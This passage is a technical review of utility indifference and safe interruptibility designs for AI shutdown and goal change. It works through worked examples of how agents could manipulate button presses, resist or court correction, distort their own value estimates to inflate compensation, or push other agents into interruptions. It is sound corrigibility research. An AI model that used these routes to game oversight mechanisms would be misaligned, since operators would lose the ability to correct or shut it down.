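In the 2010 discussion, the reader who suggested altering the AI's prior expressed this change as a filter G, to compare it with Armstrong's filter F, which turns u into u*. G gives probability zero to every world in which the measurement produces X. If the measurement is made but does not produce X, G multiplies the world's probability by 1/(1 − p). Worlds without a measurement keep their probability.

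Armstrong agreed that the two filters have the same effect, and a short calculation confirms it. Let m be the probability that someone makes the measurement, and U0 the average utility if X then does not happen. Under F, the worlds with a measurement contribute m × p × U0 + m × (1 − p) × U0. Under G, they contribute m × (1 − p) × U0/(1 − p), and both expressions equal m × U0.

G differs from ruling out X and scaling up the probabilities of all the remaining worlds. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and that only after tails it arranges a measurement in which X has probability p = 0.99. If the agent rules out X and scales up the rest, heads has a probability of 0.5/0.505, and the arrangement seems to be worth 9.9. Under G, the tails worlds without X together keep the full 0.5 probability of tails, so the arrangement is worth 5, the same as doing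 nothing.

G also requires less information than F, an advantage Armstrong doesn't mention in his reply. F requires the average utilities of every class of worlds, while G requires only p and ordinary updating on evidence.

An agent with F has accurate beliefs, so after the event it updates on X as it would on anything else and then ranks its actions by u. An agent with G can't update on X, since that would mean dividing by zero. An agent with the constant reward of Theorem 13 also has accurate beliefs, but after the event every action is worth c to it. That doesn't matter if X destroys the agent, but an agent that is supposed to shut down in an orderly way needs F.

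A designer could avoid the division by zero by giving X a prior of one in a billion. The agent would then recover after X, since the worlds with X would keep their relative probabilities. This might work for a quantum measurement, because no evidence about the result can arrive early, but it would not work for a button press, because seeing someone reach for the button could outweigh even a very small prior.

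Armstrong also worried that a self-improving AI might discover the change to its prior and undo it. But an agent certain that X can't happen expects to gain nothing by preparing for it, so it has no reason to repair its prior. The worry is more serious if the agent doesn't update by strict rules and can come to distrust its own certainties. In *The germ of an idea*, a later forum post, Armstrong wrote that indifference is often equivalent to having incorrect beliefs, "but less fragile than that". He didn't explain the remark, but the agent's behaviour after X is one good reason for it.

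In the post, Armstrong also suggested using effective disbelief in an AI's own motivation. If a designer penalises an AI for having a large impact on the world, the AI may find a harmful plan that the penalty scores as low-impact. Armstrong proposed having the AI calculate its impact as if there were no penalty. A dangerous AI would then see no need to work around the penalty, so it would predict a large impact and be penalised. A reader replied that the AI could still predict what a similar system that knew about the penalty would do, and notice how useful that was. An AI unable to make such predictions might be badly crippled.

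### Fixed weights for the two branches

Disbelief is one case of a more general rule. Before the button is pressed or left alone, the agent values each action a at

(1 − w) × E[U_N | no press; a] + w × E[U_S | press; a].

An ordinary agent sets w to the real probability of a press, which its action may change. Compensation in the style of Soares and colleagues fixes w at 0, the opposite reset fixes it at 1, and the rule in Arbital's article on utility indifference fixes it at 0.25.

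Take actions A and B from the earlier example, and add an action C that sacrifices half a unit of A's normal utility to make a shutdown go better:

| Action | U_N without a press | U_S with a press | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | **10** | 8.25 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | **6** |
| C | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | **8.5** | 5.5 |

With a weight of 0.25, the agent gives up some utility to prepare. It would do so at any weight between one sixth and 0.75, where B overtakes C.

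A positive weight doesn't stop the agent from managing the news, but it limits the apparent gain. With Arbital's weights, an agent that commits to pressing the button if its lottery ticket loses acts as if the ticket had a 75 per cent chance of winning, whereas the compensated agent acts as if it were sure to win.

Requiring w to match the real probability of a press does not help either. Arbital's article discusses this requirement as a simpler form of Olah and Taylor's proposal. The agent treats w as fixed while choosing, but may only settle on an action that makes w correct. Suppose an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of striking, and w starts at 0.1. Pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes seems to cut the risk to 10 per cent, but it makes the real probability of a press 99 per cent. With w at 0.99, pressing if and only if the asteroid misses seems better, but that makes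 the real probability 1 per cent. With w at 0.01, the first plan seems best again, so the agent never settles.

A reader of *Corrigibility* proposed a way to keep a fixed weight w without conditioning on the button. After every observation, if nobody has pressed the button, the agent gets (1 − w) times the U_N it achieves, plus w times the best U_S it could have achieved from there. If somebody has pressed it, the agent gets w times the U_S it achieves, plus (1 − w) times the best U_N it could have achieved. In the coin-and-arm example, tails now counts as 0 under U_N whether or not the arm presses the button, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm. The agent also prepares for shutdown in proportion to w.

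This seems better than a correction with zero weight, but it doesn't make the agent indifferent to the press itself. The highest U_N the agent can achieve may be lower after a press than before it, for instance because worried engineers have surrounded the machine. The agent then has a reason to avoid the press, as it did with the random gate in the wire.

### No preparation for the ignored event

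An agent that ignores an event won't give up any utility to prepare for it. Suppose saving its work lowers its utility by 0.1 but preserves work worth 5 if someone shuts it down. With a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, saving has an expected net gain of 1.4. An agent built to ignore shutdown counts only the loss of 0.1, so it never saves. For the same reason, it won't maintain its shutdown mechanism if doing so lowers its utility.

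Other people can exploit this. The agent would sign a contract that pays it 1 today and costs a million if anyone switches it off, because it ignores outcomes in which it is switched off. The loss would fall on the agent's owner, who would discover it on pressing the button. A designer would therefore have to limit what the agent can sign away, and would need some understanding of the harm it could do.

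If the ignored event is the normal case, the agent's everyday work suffers. A question-answering system that acts as if nobody will read its answers has no reason to manipulate its readers, but its forecasts describe a world without those answers. A reader of *The germ of an idea* pointed out that such forecasts become less relevant the more good the system does. If the system predicts an epidemic and people act on the warning, its forecast gives the number of deaths there would have been if nobody had read it.

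## Compensating an agent for a change of goal or policy

An agent judges any new goal by the goals it has now, so it can gain by influencing which goals it acquires. Armstrong called this motivated value selection in his 2015 paper and proposed a correction term to remove the motive.

### Steering future values

In Armstrong's Cake or Death problem, named after a comedy sketch, an agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers, whose answer would settle the matter. By its present values, which weight both goals equally, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it therefore causes three deaths. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths, so asking is worth 1 on average.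 The agent doesn't ask, because 1 is less than 1.5.

The obvious fix is to make the agent judge each future by the values it would hold in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, while not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent asks. But if the agent has already worked out that the programmers will say "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth only 1, and the agent again prefers not to ask.

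Armstrong's stricter requirement is that no action may change the expected probability that a given goal is the right one. An agent that knows it would be told "cake" if it asked must already value only cake. But an agent can meet this requirement and still have a reason not to ask. Suppose it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, will learn which is easier before it has to act, and expects the programmers to say that the harder one is the right goal. Cake and death stay equally likely whether or not it asks, but asking cuts its expected utility from 1.5 to 1. The requirement therefore has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets this stronger version, and he suspected that it might be too strong to be useful. He turned to compensation as a rougher but more direct solution.

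### The price of a new goal

*Proper value learning through indifference*, an earlier forum post by Armstrong, uses a charity example to work out the right amount of compensation. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that money does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. Giving the Against Malaria Foundation £9 a day, rather than the full £10, is enough to persuade the donor to switch to Oxfam, because the donor values £10 for Oxfam as much as £1 for the Against Malaria Foundation. If an agent has a utility function, the designer can compensate it in utility instead of money.

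Let u be the agent's present utility function and v the new one (the post calls them v and w). The designer has to compensate the agent with the u it would expect if it kept its goal, minus the v it would expect after the change. The analogy suggests measuring both terms in u, but that fails when the two functions differ by a constant. If v is u − 10, the agent behaves the same under both functions, so the compensation comes to zero. Its utility still drops by 10 when the change happens, so it would resist. If v is u + 10, the compensation is again zero, and the agent would sacrifice up to 10 units of utility to bring the change about.

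The agent therefore maximises a running total U. Before the change, U = u + K, where K is the sum of the constants left over from earlier changes. (Armstrong's paper writes C for K.) After the change,

U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + K.

Here u→v is the event that the change goes through, and u→u is the event that something blocks it. After the change, the agent pursues v. As in the correction for shutdown, the subtracted term removes any reason to seek the change, and the added term removes any reason to resist it.

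The added term makes sense only if the change can fail. Armstrong therefore sends the instruction to change through a random gate like the one in his shutdown wire. If the gate blocks the signal, it does so permanently, and the agent keeps u. The forum post suggests a one in 10^100 chance of a block. The two expectations must also be finite, so the utility functions must be bounded, or the agent must at least be unable to produce unbounded utility.

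Suppose the agent expects v to yield 100 and an unchanged u to yield 20, and K is zero. After the change its total is v − 100 + 20, which it expects to equal 20, the same as it expects if the gate blocks the change. The correction doesn't weaken its pursuit of v afterwards, because both expectations are fixed at the moment of the change. If it then gets 130 from v, its total is 50.

In Cake or Death, the agent expects a utility of 1.5 if it keeps its divided goal. With compensation, it expects 1 − 1 + 1.5 if the programmers say "cake" and 3 − 3 + 1.5 if they say "death". Both equal 1.5, so the agent has no reason to avoid asking them, even when it knows what they will say.

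The post *Learning values versus indifference* contrasts the compensated agent with an ordinary value learner, which has an incentive both to continue the learning process and to manipulate it. The compensated agent has neither incentive. Armstrong prefers to start from indifference and add any desire to learn as a separate, adjustable component, because an AI with a strong desire to improve its values might pursue this dangerously. The added component would make the agent less indifferent, but its designers could calculate by how much.

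A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that such an AI doesn't learn values but only lets people give it new ones, and that it would let a saboteur do the same. Armstrong replied that the compensation applies only to changes made in a specified way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and that the agent would resist any others. Much therefore depends on the specification. Armstrong acknowledges that an agent with a stupid rule for changing its goals will change them stupidly, and the agent would not resist a saboteur who satisfied the rule.

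### Behaviour before the change

In Theorem 4.1 of the 2015 paper, Armstrong uses three lemmas to prove that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Lemma 4.2 concerns an agent that can choose, without reducing u, whether its next goal will be v or w. Suppose it expects 100 from v, 7 from w and 20 from an unchanged u. Choosing v gives 100 − 100 + 20, and choosing w gives 7 − 7 + 20, so it is indifferent between them. Since w could be u itself, it is also indifferent to whether its goal changes. If choosing reduced u even slightly, the agent wouldn't choose.

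In Lemma 4.3, the agent can take actions that affect v but not u. For example, it might stockpile materials that are useful only for v, raising its expected v from 100 to 150. The subtracted term then also rises to 150, so the total stays at 20. For the same reason, the agent gains nothing by destroying such materials. This works only if the subtracted term reflects the agent's situation at the moment of the change. If the designer had fixed the term at 100 in advance, the agent would gain 50 by stockpiling.

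Lemma 4.4 is about timing. Suppose the agent can produce 3 units of u now, or wait and produce 5 later, but its goal will have changed to v by then. If it acts now, E(u | u→u) is 3. If it waits, E(u | u→u) is 5, because an agent whose goal hadn't changed would go on to produce the 5. So it waits. By then it no longer wants u, so it produces none.

This is wasteful by the standard of u, but it benefits the operators because the agent doesn't rush to secure what it can for its old goal before the deadline. Armstrong considers this lemma important because it shows that the agent doesn't treat the change as a special time or plan around it.

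A single calculation covers all three lemmas. Let a be any action the agent could take before a signal that it knows is coming, and leave out K. If the gate blocks the signal, the agent expects E(u | u→u; a). If the signal gets through, it expects

E(v | u→v; a) − E(v | u→v; a) + E(u | u→u; a)
= E(u | u→u; a).

The two are equal, so the chance of a block drops out of the calculation, as the probability of a press did in the theorem of Soares and colleagues. The agent chooses the action with the highest E(u | u→u; a), as if it expected to keep u forever.

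Such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. Armstrong calls this a feature of the design, because indifference requires it, but admits it may be undesirable. His later post *Double indifference is better indifference* adds that the agent will accept bets at any odds against ever becoming a v-maximiser.

### When a press fails

In the same discussion, Jessica Taylor described a plan that seemed to defeat the formula. An agent that wants paperclips builds a helper and then goes to sleep. The helper will receive enough material for between 1 and 10 paperclips, each number equally likely. It can also press a button that changes the original agent's goal to staples, of which it can make 42. The agent programs the helper to press the button if it receives material for 5 paperclips or fewer, and to make paperclips otherwise.

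If u→u means that nobody pressed the button, the agent keeps its goal only when the helper received material for 6 to 10 paperclips, so E(u | u→u) is 8. The correction then makes a press worth 42 − 42 + 8 = 8. The plan is therefore worth 8 whether or not anyone presses the button, while a helper that never touches the button makes 5.5 paperclips on average. This gives the agent a reason to arrange for its goal to change when it has bad luck, like the agent that built an arm to press its shutdown button after tails.

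Armstrong replied that he had been sloppy with his definitions. In his proposal, u→u means that someone presses the button and the change then fails. After a press, the helper has material for 3 paperclips on average, so a press is worth 42 − 42 + 3, or 3. The whole plan is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3, or 5.5, the same as leaving the button alone.

This answer has the same drawback as the random gate in the shutdown wire, because people may react badly when the change fails. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* argues that relying on telling them not to resort to bombs is brittle and unrealistic. In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Armstrong conceded that a failed change may not be equivalent to an unchanging goal when other agents are involved. He added that others can penalise any agent for its motives, so the problem isn't specific to his design. That's a fair reply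 about strangers, but it doesn't address the reaction of operators who have just watched their own attempt at correction fail.

### A change at a scheduled time

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the failed signal by fixing the time of the change in advance. Up to time t the agent should maximise a reward function R, including planning for the long term, and after t it should maximise R′. Just after the change, when its history is h, it receives the corrective reward

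C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h).

V*(R, h) is the highest expected reward under R that any policy could achieve from that point. V(R′, π_A, h) is the reward under R′ that the agent expects from its own policy π_A. Both values include whatever happened before the change, because a reward function in their paper scores complete histories. The agent maximises R′ + C.

By Theorem 17, the agent's actions are optimal for R up to time t and for R′ afterwards. After the change, the agent has already received C and cannot alter it, so only R′ affects its choices.

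Before the change, take an earlier history g. The agent expects R′ to yield V(R′, π_A, g). It also expects to receive C, which depends on which history h follows. Its expected total is

V(R′, π_A, g) + average of V*(R, h) − average of V(R′, π_A, h),

where the averages run over the histories that could follow g under the agent's policy. The last average is just V(R′, π_A, g) calculated in two stages, first for each h and then across them, so it cancels the first term. Only the average of V*(R, h) is left. This is what the agent would expect by R's standard if it followed its own policy up to the change and the best policy for R from then on. To maximise it, the agent has to act before the change as an R-maximiser would that expected to carry on for ever.

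Suppose the agent has two plans for the time before the change:

| Plan | Best available under R | Expected under R′ | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the old goal | 20 | 100 | −80 | **20** |
| Prepare for the new goal | 15 | 300 | −285 | 15 |

Without the correction, an agent that counted only R′ would prepare for the new goal. The correction makes the agent do what is best for R, regardless of the extra 200 under R′.

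The 2015 formula compares the change with an event that could happen, in which a signal fails. The 2017 formula instead calculates what the best policy for R would have earned, so there is no failed attempt for people to react to. However, the 2017 theorem covers only a change that is certain to come at a known time, not cases where operators decide along the way whether to make one.

The formula for C also includes the agent's own policy. Suppose the agent commits to a complete policy at the outset and the designer calculates C from that policy. C then subtracts whatever R′ the agent plans to earn after the change, so every plan for the later period is equally good, including doing nothing. The agent has a reason to pursue R′ only because it actually chooses its later actions when the time comes, after C is fixed.

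If the wristband robot's goal changes from R_a to R_d once it has dealt with a guest at the door, the corrective reward removes its motive to give everyone a wristband.

### One formula for goals and policies

Operators may want to change what an agent does without changing what it wants, for example by making a robot step back from a cliff. Armstrong's February 2017 note *Indifference and compensatory rewards* treats such an interruption and a change of goal as the same problem. If an agent has reward R0 and follows policy π0, and operators want it to have reward R1 and follow policy π1, the compensation is

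V(R0 | π0) − V(R1 | π1),

where V is the reward the agent itself expects, given the policy. If an agent expects 10 from its own policy and 2 from the one its operators impose, it needs a payment of 8 to be indifferent. *All the indifference designs* suggests going further and treating a change of goal as a change of policy, in which the new policy also "chooses" to claim its reward from R1.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) showed that for some learning agents, the compensation for an interruption is zero. Its first example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is then worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers wanted it to learn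 the original task.

Orseau and Armstrong first treat the interruption as a change in the robot's policy rather than an event in its surroundings. Pressing the button makes the robot follow another policy for a while, such as driving back inside instead of being carried, and its learning algorithm processes this as the robot's own choice. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to behave in the long run as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

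Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both keep an estimate, Q, of the future reward from taking each action in each state. After an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, both methods update the estimate for that action:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (r + γ × value of s′).

The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate, and the discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning values s′ at the highest Q of any action available there, while Sarsa uses the Q of the action the agent takes next.

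If an interruption forces a bad action in s′, Q-learning ignores it, because the best available action is still as good as before. The agent's estimates don't depend on the policy it happens to be following, which is what "off-policy" means. An interruption also leaves the reward function alone, so V(R0 | π0) and V(R1 | π1) are equal and no compensation is due. (A change of goal would still require compensation, since R0 and R1 would then differ.)

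Sarsa counts the forced action against the step that led to it. Let a be the action the agent's own policy would have taken in s′ and a′ the action the interruption makes it take. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculate the correction as the difference between the two updates:

αγ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)].

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and values of 10 for a and 2 for a′, the correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × 8, or 0.72. Suppose the old estimate was 8 and the reward is 1. An uninterrupted agent would update its estimate to 8.2. The interrupted agent gets 7.48, and adding 0.72 restores the 8.2. If the designer added the correction to the reward instead of the estimate, it would have to be 7.2, because the learning rate would scale it down.

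Orseau and Armstrong's own fix, "Safe Sarsa", has the same effect. It updates its estimates with an action drawn from the agent's usual policy, even if an interruption makes the agent take a different one. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa isn't.

In their counterexample for ordinary Sarsa, an agent can stay in a safe state and earn 0.9 at every step, or move to a second state and earn 1 at every step. In the second state, an interruption can force it to take an action that earns nothing. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that includes interruptions in its estimates learns to stay where nobody can interrupt it.

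These guarantees depend on the agent trying every action in every state infinitely often. An interruption that always worked could prevent this, so Orseau and Armstrong let a button press fail with a probability that shrinks over time. In one of their examples, this probability is proportional to 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a press still fails about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but leaves the agent fewer chances to explore. This is awkward for a safety device because the button is least reliable early in training, when the agent is least competent.

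They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though such an agent could not be built. They offer this result as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would have to resist interruption. They are unsure whether all learning algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and name methods that search directly for a good policy as a doubtful case.

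Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. If operators switch an agent off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, they want it to leave its work in good order first. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution. The corrective reward of Theorem 17 wouldn't work, because it makes the agent ignore the approaching change.

### Changing the estimates

The compensation depends on the agent's own estimates, which an agent able to modify itself may be able to change. *Double indifference is better indifference* points out that an agent expecting a change of goal gains by adopting estimates that are too high for E(u | u→u) and too low for E(v | u→v). Suppose its original estimates are 20 and 100. If the agent switches to a method that gives 50 and 60, its total after the change is v − 60 + 50, which is worth 90 instead of 20 by its original estimate of v. The agent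 has some reason for restraint, since it will have to use the new estimates in later decisions, but it can still distort them somewhat.

The post's remedy is a second layer of compensation, which the agent receives when its estimates change. This layer cancels the corrections the agent expects in future and replaces them with the same corrections calculated from its present estimates. It leaves the other effects of the change in place, because a more accurate way of estimating is worth having. The second layer is unnecessary if the agent expects each new way of estimating to agree, on average, with the one before it. This condition holds for ordinary learning from evidence but not for self-serving changes to the estimates.

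### Repeated changes

The 2015 formula allows for any number of permitted changes. Suppose the agent's goal changed from u to v with a correction of −100 + 20, so that K is now −80. As it makes progress, the agent comes to expect 110 from v, for a total of 30. Its operators then change its goal to w, from which it expects 7. The new total is w − 7 + 110 − 80, so the agent still expects 30. It keeps credit for its progress under v and neither gains nor loses from the second change. At the start, the agent values a series of such changes as much as keeping its first goal forever.

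*Indifference* (Armstrong, 2019) extends corrective rewards to reward functions that can change at every step, using a formalism Armstrong developed with Henrik Åslund. At each step, a set of observable switches determines the agent's current reward function. The agent receives the reward given by the function in force one step earlier, plus a correction. The correction is what that earlier function would yield from then on if kept, minus what the new function would yield if kept.

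The proof works backwards from the last step. There is no future to compensate for at that step, so the agent does what is best under the reward function in force. One step earlier, the correction the agent expects replaces all later rewards with what the reward function in force at that step would have yielded. The same argument applies to each earlier step, so the agent always behaves as if its current reward function were permanent.

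### Several agents

An agent that is indifferent to its own interruptions may still learn to prevent another agent's. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for getting too close to the car in front. Adam often takes control of his car to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and both cars go faster. Adam is then afraid to brake even when snow makes it necessary.

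Nobody has disabled Adam's brake, and his car isn't resisting him. Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's car, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent wouldn't prevent the problem.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different standard for groups of agents. Interruptions must not stop the agents from trying every action in every state, and must not affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given experience. Agents that observe everyone's actions and estimate the value of each combination can meet this standard with Q-learning. Agents that keep estimates only for their own actions can fail to meet it even in a game with a single state, because they mistake the effects of other agents' interruptions for the effects of their own choices.

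The agents can meet the standard if they can detect interruptions and discard the observations these would distort. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with their way of discarding observations, the remaining ones follow the same probabilities as they would without interruptions. Even so, interruptions can lead agents to try some actions more often than others. Where the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may push them towards one of these.

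Armstrong's 2019 post adapts the example to two cars training for a race. The race will take place in the tropics, but the training track sometimes has ice. When a car skids, its operators brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Car 2 then discovers that it can force Car 1 onto the ice. Because Car 1 is compensated, it loses nothing and doesn't try to avoid the ice. Car 2 is more likely to win because its rival has slowed down, and Car 1 soon learns to force Car 2 onto the ice too.

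Armstrong's solution is to correct every agent's reward whenever any agent's reward function changes. Winning is worth 1, and a car's reward function becomes a flat zero while its operators are braking it. Car 1 has a 60 per cent chance of winning and Car 2 has a 40 per cent chance, unless the operators brake Car 1, in which case Car 2 is certain to win:

| | Expects without braking | Expects if Car 1 is braked | Correction | Total |
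|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither car now gains or loses from the braking. These numbers hold only if the ice itself makes no difference to who wins. If skidding alone would cut Car 1's chance to 30 per cent, the corrections would be +0.3 and −0.3. Car 2 would then end up with 0.7 and still have a reason to push Car 1 onto the ice. The correction removes only the advantage Car 2 gets from the operators' response, so the designers would need another rule against pushing.

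In the comments, David Manheim argued that agents' exploiting each other's interruptions is one example of a wider problem, in which agents that each behave correctly alone can corrupt the whole system when they interact. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that the original corrections worked as he had designed them to, and that indifference to other agents' interruptions has to be designed for separately.

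Manheim accepted that the new correction was an improvement, but he pointed out that to calculate it for one agent, the designer has to know a great deal about all the others, including how they would have acted under reward functions they don't have. The scheme is therefore vulnerable to agents that join later. If a third car entered the race without such a correction, it could profit from pushing either of the others onto the ice.

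## What the correction term must know about the agent's values

Every correction term subtracts one expected value and adds another, so something has to calculate both. Armstrong claimed in 2010 that a designer needs only "access to u and the ability to change it (or check it)" to do this, and no further understanding of u. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same claim for all their indifference methods, which they say would work on a reward too complex for people to understand. If they are right, a designer can remove an agent's motive to resist its off switch without knowing whether the agent's goals are good.

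### Computing u and understanding it

Someone can compute u for any world described to them without understanding u, which means knowing which worlds an agent that maximises it will bring about. Suppose a sorting machine's utility is the percentage of the letters in its building that are in the right tray. Anyone can compute this for a given arrangement of letters, but it is harder to foresee that the machine can score 100 per cent by burning every letter with an illegible address.

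A reader of Armstrong's 2010 forum post thought this distinction was no use to the designer. The reader argued that a designer who can inspect the utility function can check whether it scores the outcomes people want above the ones they don't, and so doesn't need a correction, while a designer who can't inspect it can't correct it either. Armstrong replied that knowing what u is and working out whether it leads to outcomes people like are completely different things. People have little grasp of the range of possible outcomes, and can't even imagine some of the ones they wouldn't want.

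Armstrong is right about this. The reader's check covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of, so the sorting machine passes the check until somebody thinks of fire. The correction doesn't have this gap, because it averages u over whatever the agent expects to happen, including the results of plans that nobody has foreseen.

The reader's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that people would build an autonomous AI only if its utility were not separable. If utility were a self-contained piece of code, they could build a system that only scores their possible actions, and then take the best one themselves. An autonomous AI's utility must therefore be spread over a huge number of inputs and internal calculations, which leaves nothing to attach a correction to. This doesn't follow, since people may want an agent simply because it can act without waiting for them. But the worry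 about separable code is sound. Armstrong conceded that something has to represent u, at least roughly, perhaps a simple subroutine, or the AI itself when it designs its next version. If an agent's preferences are spread across the weights of a neural network, there may be no function for the subroutine to call.

Another reader doubted that a correction could be simpler than the utility function it corrects. Armstrong answered that his rule fits into a blog post no matter how complicated u is. The rule is indeed short, but applying it means evaluating u over all the ways the future might go, which is far more work than evaluating u once.

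The dilemma in the reader's first argument counts against a different proposal. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to constraints. One constraint is that the human always asks for shutdown when continuing would be worse for the human. Checking this requires the human's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt point out, a designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and instructions would be much less useful. The correction term needs only the agent's utility function, which may be quite wrong.

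### What the formulas take as inputs

The correction has to use u in the agent's own units. Doubling a utility function leaves an agent's ordinary choices as they were, but it upsets the correction. Suppose the designer believes that the agent expects 10 from U_N without a press and 3 from U_S with one, and so sets the correction at 7. If the agent's real U_N is twice as large, continuing is worth 20 to it and a press is still worth 3 + 7 = 10. Adding a constant to U_N alone also upsets the balance. A designer therefore can't find the correction by watching how the agent does its normal work, because agents with all these versions of U_N would work in the same way. (Armstrong's 2010 rule uses the same u on both sides of the event, so an added constant cancels out, but a change of scale doesn't.)

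The correction term must also use the agent's probabilities, even when the designer's are more accurate. Suppose a project is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The designer correctly puts its chance of success at 90 per cent, but the agent puts it at 50 per cent. If the designer offers 9 for shutting down, the agent gets 4 more than the 5 it expects from carrying on, so it will want someone to press the shutdown button.

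Both averages must also assume the policy the agent would actually follow. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's scheduled change of goal, the corrective reward credits the agent with the most that any policy could have earned under the old reward. A perfect maximiser would have earned that amount anyway, but an agent that expected to earn only 15 out of a possible 20 would gain 5 from the change. If its operators decided whether to make the change, the agent would have a reason to get them to make it. Their more general definition avoids this by using the agent's own estimate of what its old policy would have earned.

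Both a program and the agent must be able to recognise the event. Carey and Everitt's model separates the human's request, the agent's decision to obey and the actual shutdown (including that of any helpers). If the agent is unsure whether a request has come, it maximises a mixture of U_N and U_S, weighted by how likely it thinks a request is. (Carey and Everitt write R^N and R^S for these functions, and H = 0 for a request to shut down.) The correction can't change the agent's choice at this stage, because it adds the same amount whatever the agent does next. If carrying on has a utility of 10 when nobody has made a request, shutting down has a utility of 3 when somebody has, and the wrong choice has a utility of 0, the agent shuts down only when it is more than 10/13, or about 77 per cent, sure of the request.

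The designer can lower this threshold by raising the penalty for disobedience. If U_S instead gives 0 for shutting down and −1,000 for carrying on after a request, the agent shuts down once it is about 1 per cent sure. The larger penalty doesn't give the agent a new motive to prevent requests, because the correction subtracts whatever the agent expects from U_S.

Carey and Everitt also assume that every instruction has a nonzero probability under every policy, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero. As with a change of goal, the utilities must also be bounded, or at least have finite averages. Suppose carrying on gives the agent a gamble that yields utility 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each outcome adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite, and so is the bonus. If shutdown offers the same gamble, the correction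 is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

Supplying this information doesn't require anyone to understand U_N, but someone must understand U_S. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can write U_S, though they call this assumption unrealistic. Suppose an agent is putting up a building when the shutdown command comes. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down everything it has started, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. Carey and Everitt give a similar example of a system in charge of an electricity network. The correction balances U_N against whatever U_S the programmers have written, so it can make an agent perfectly indifferent to a badly designed shutdown.

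### Solving the agent's planning problem

The bonus in the correction term depends on what the agent would have done next if nobody had pressed the button. That action depends on what the agent would have observed, and so on through the last step. Calculating the bonus therefore means solving the agent's own planning problem.

Carey and Everitt write this out as an algorithm. It has to find the best later policy for every possible first policy before calculating the compensation. With ten first actions, ten observations and ten second actions, it has to evaluate 1,000 combinations. In a longer interaction, the correction needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. With ten actions and ten observations in each round, there are 100 histories after one round and 10^20 after ten, so a real system would have to estimate the correction.

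In a small enough world, a program can calculate the correction term. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates agents that make cars and have a correction function for a button press. One simulation recreates the arm of Soares and colleagues. At the third time step, the agent can gamble on making 20 cars, twice the normal number. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button. Two of the correction functions calculate expected utility by first going back one step in time, which gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the button. If its chance of winning is one half or more, the agent fails the requirement that it have no incentive to cause a press. The fault is in which futures the functions average, so more computing power wouldn't fix it.

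An agent that plans perfectly doesn't need the value of the correction term f(a1). By Theorem 4 of *Corrigibility*, the corrected agent chooses its first action to maximise expected U_N given no press, and maximises U_S after a press. A designer who writes the planning procedure could program these two rules directly without calculating f(a1). The size of the correction matters when an agent learns from the compensatory rewards it receives, or when a separate program adds the correction to the agent's existing utility function.

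### What an error does

Suppose the payment is wrong by an amount e, so that a press after action a is worth E[U_N | no press; a] + e to the agent. Let q be the probability of a press after a. The action's expected utility is then

(1 − q) × E[U_N | no press; a] + q × (E[U_N | no press; a] + e)
= E[U_N | no press; a] + P(press | a) × e.

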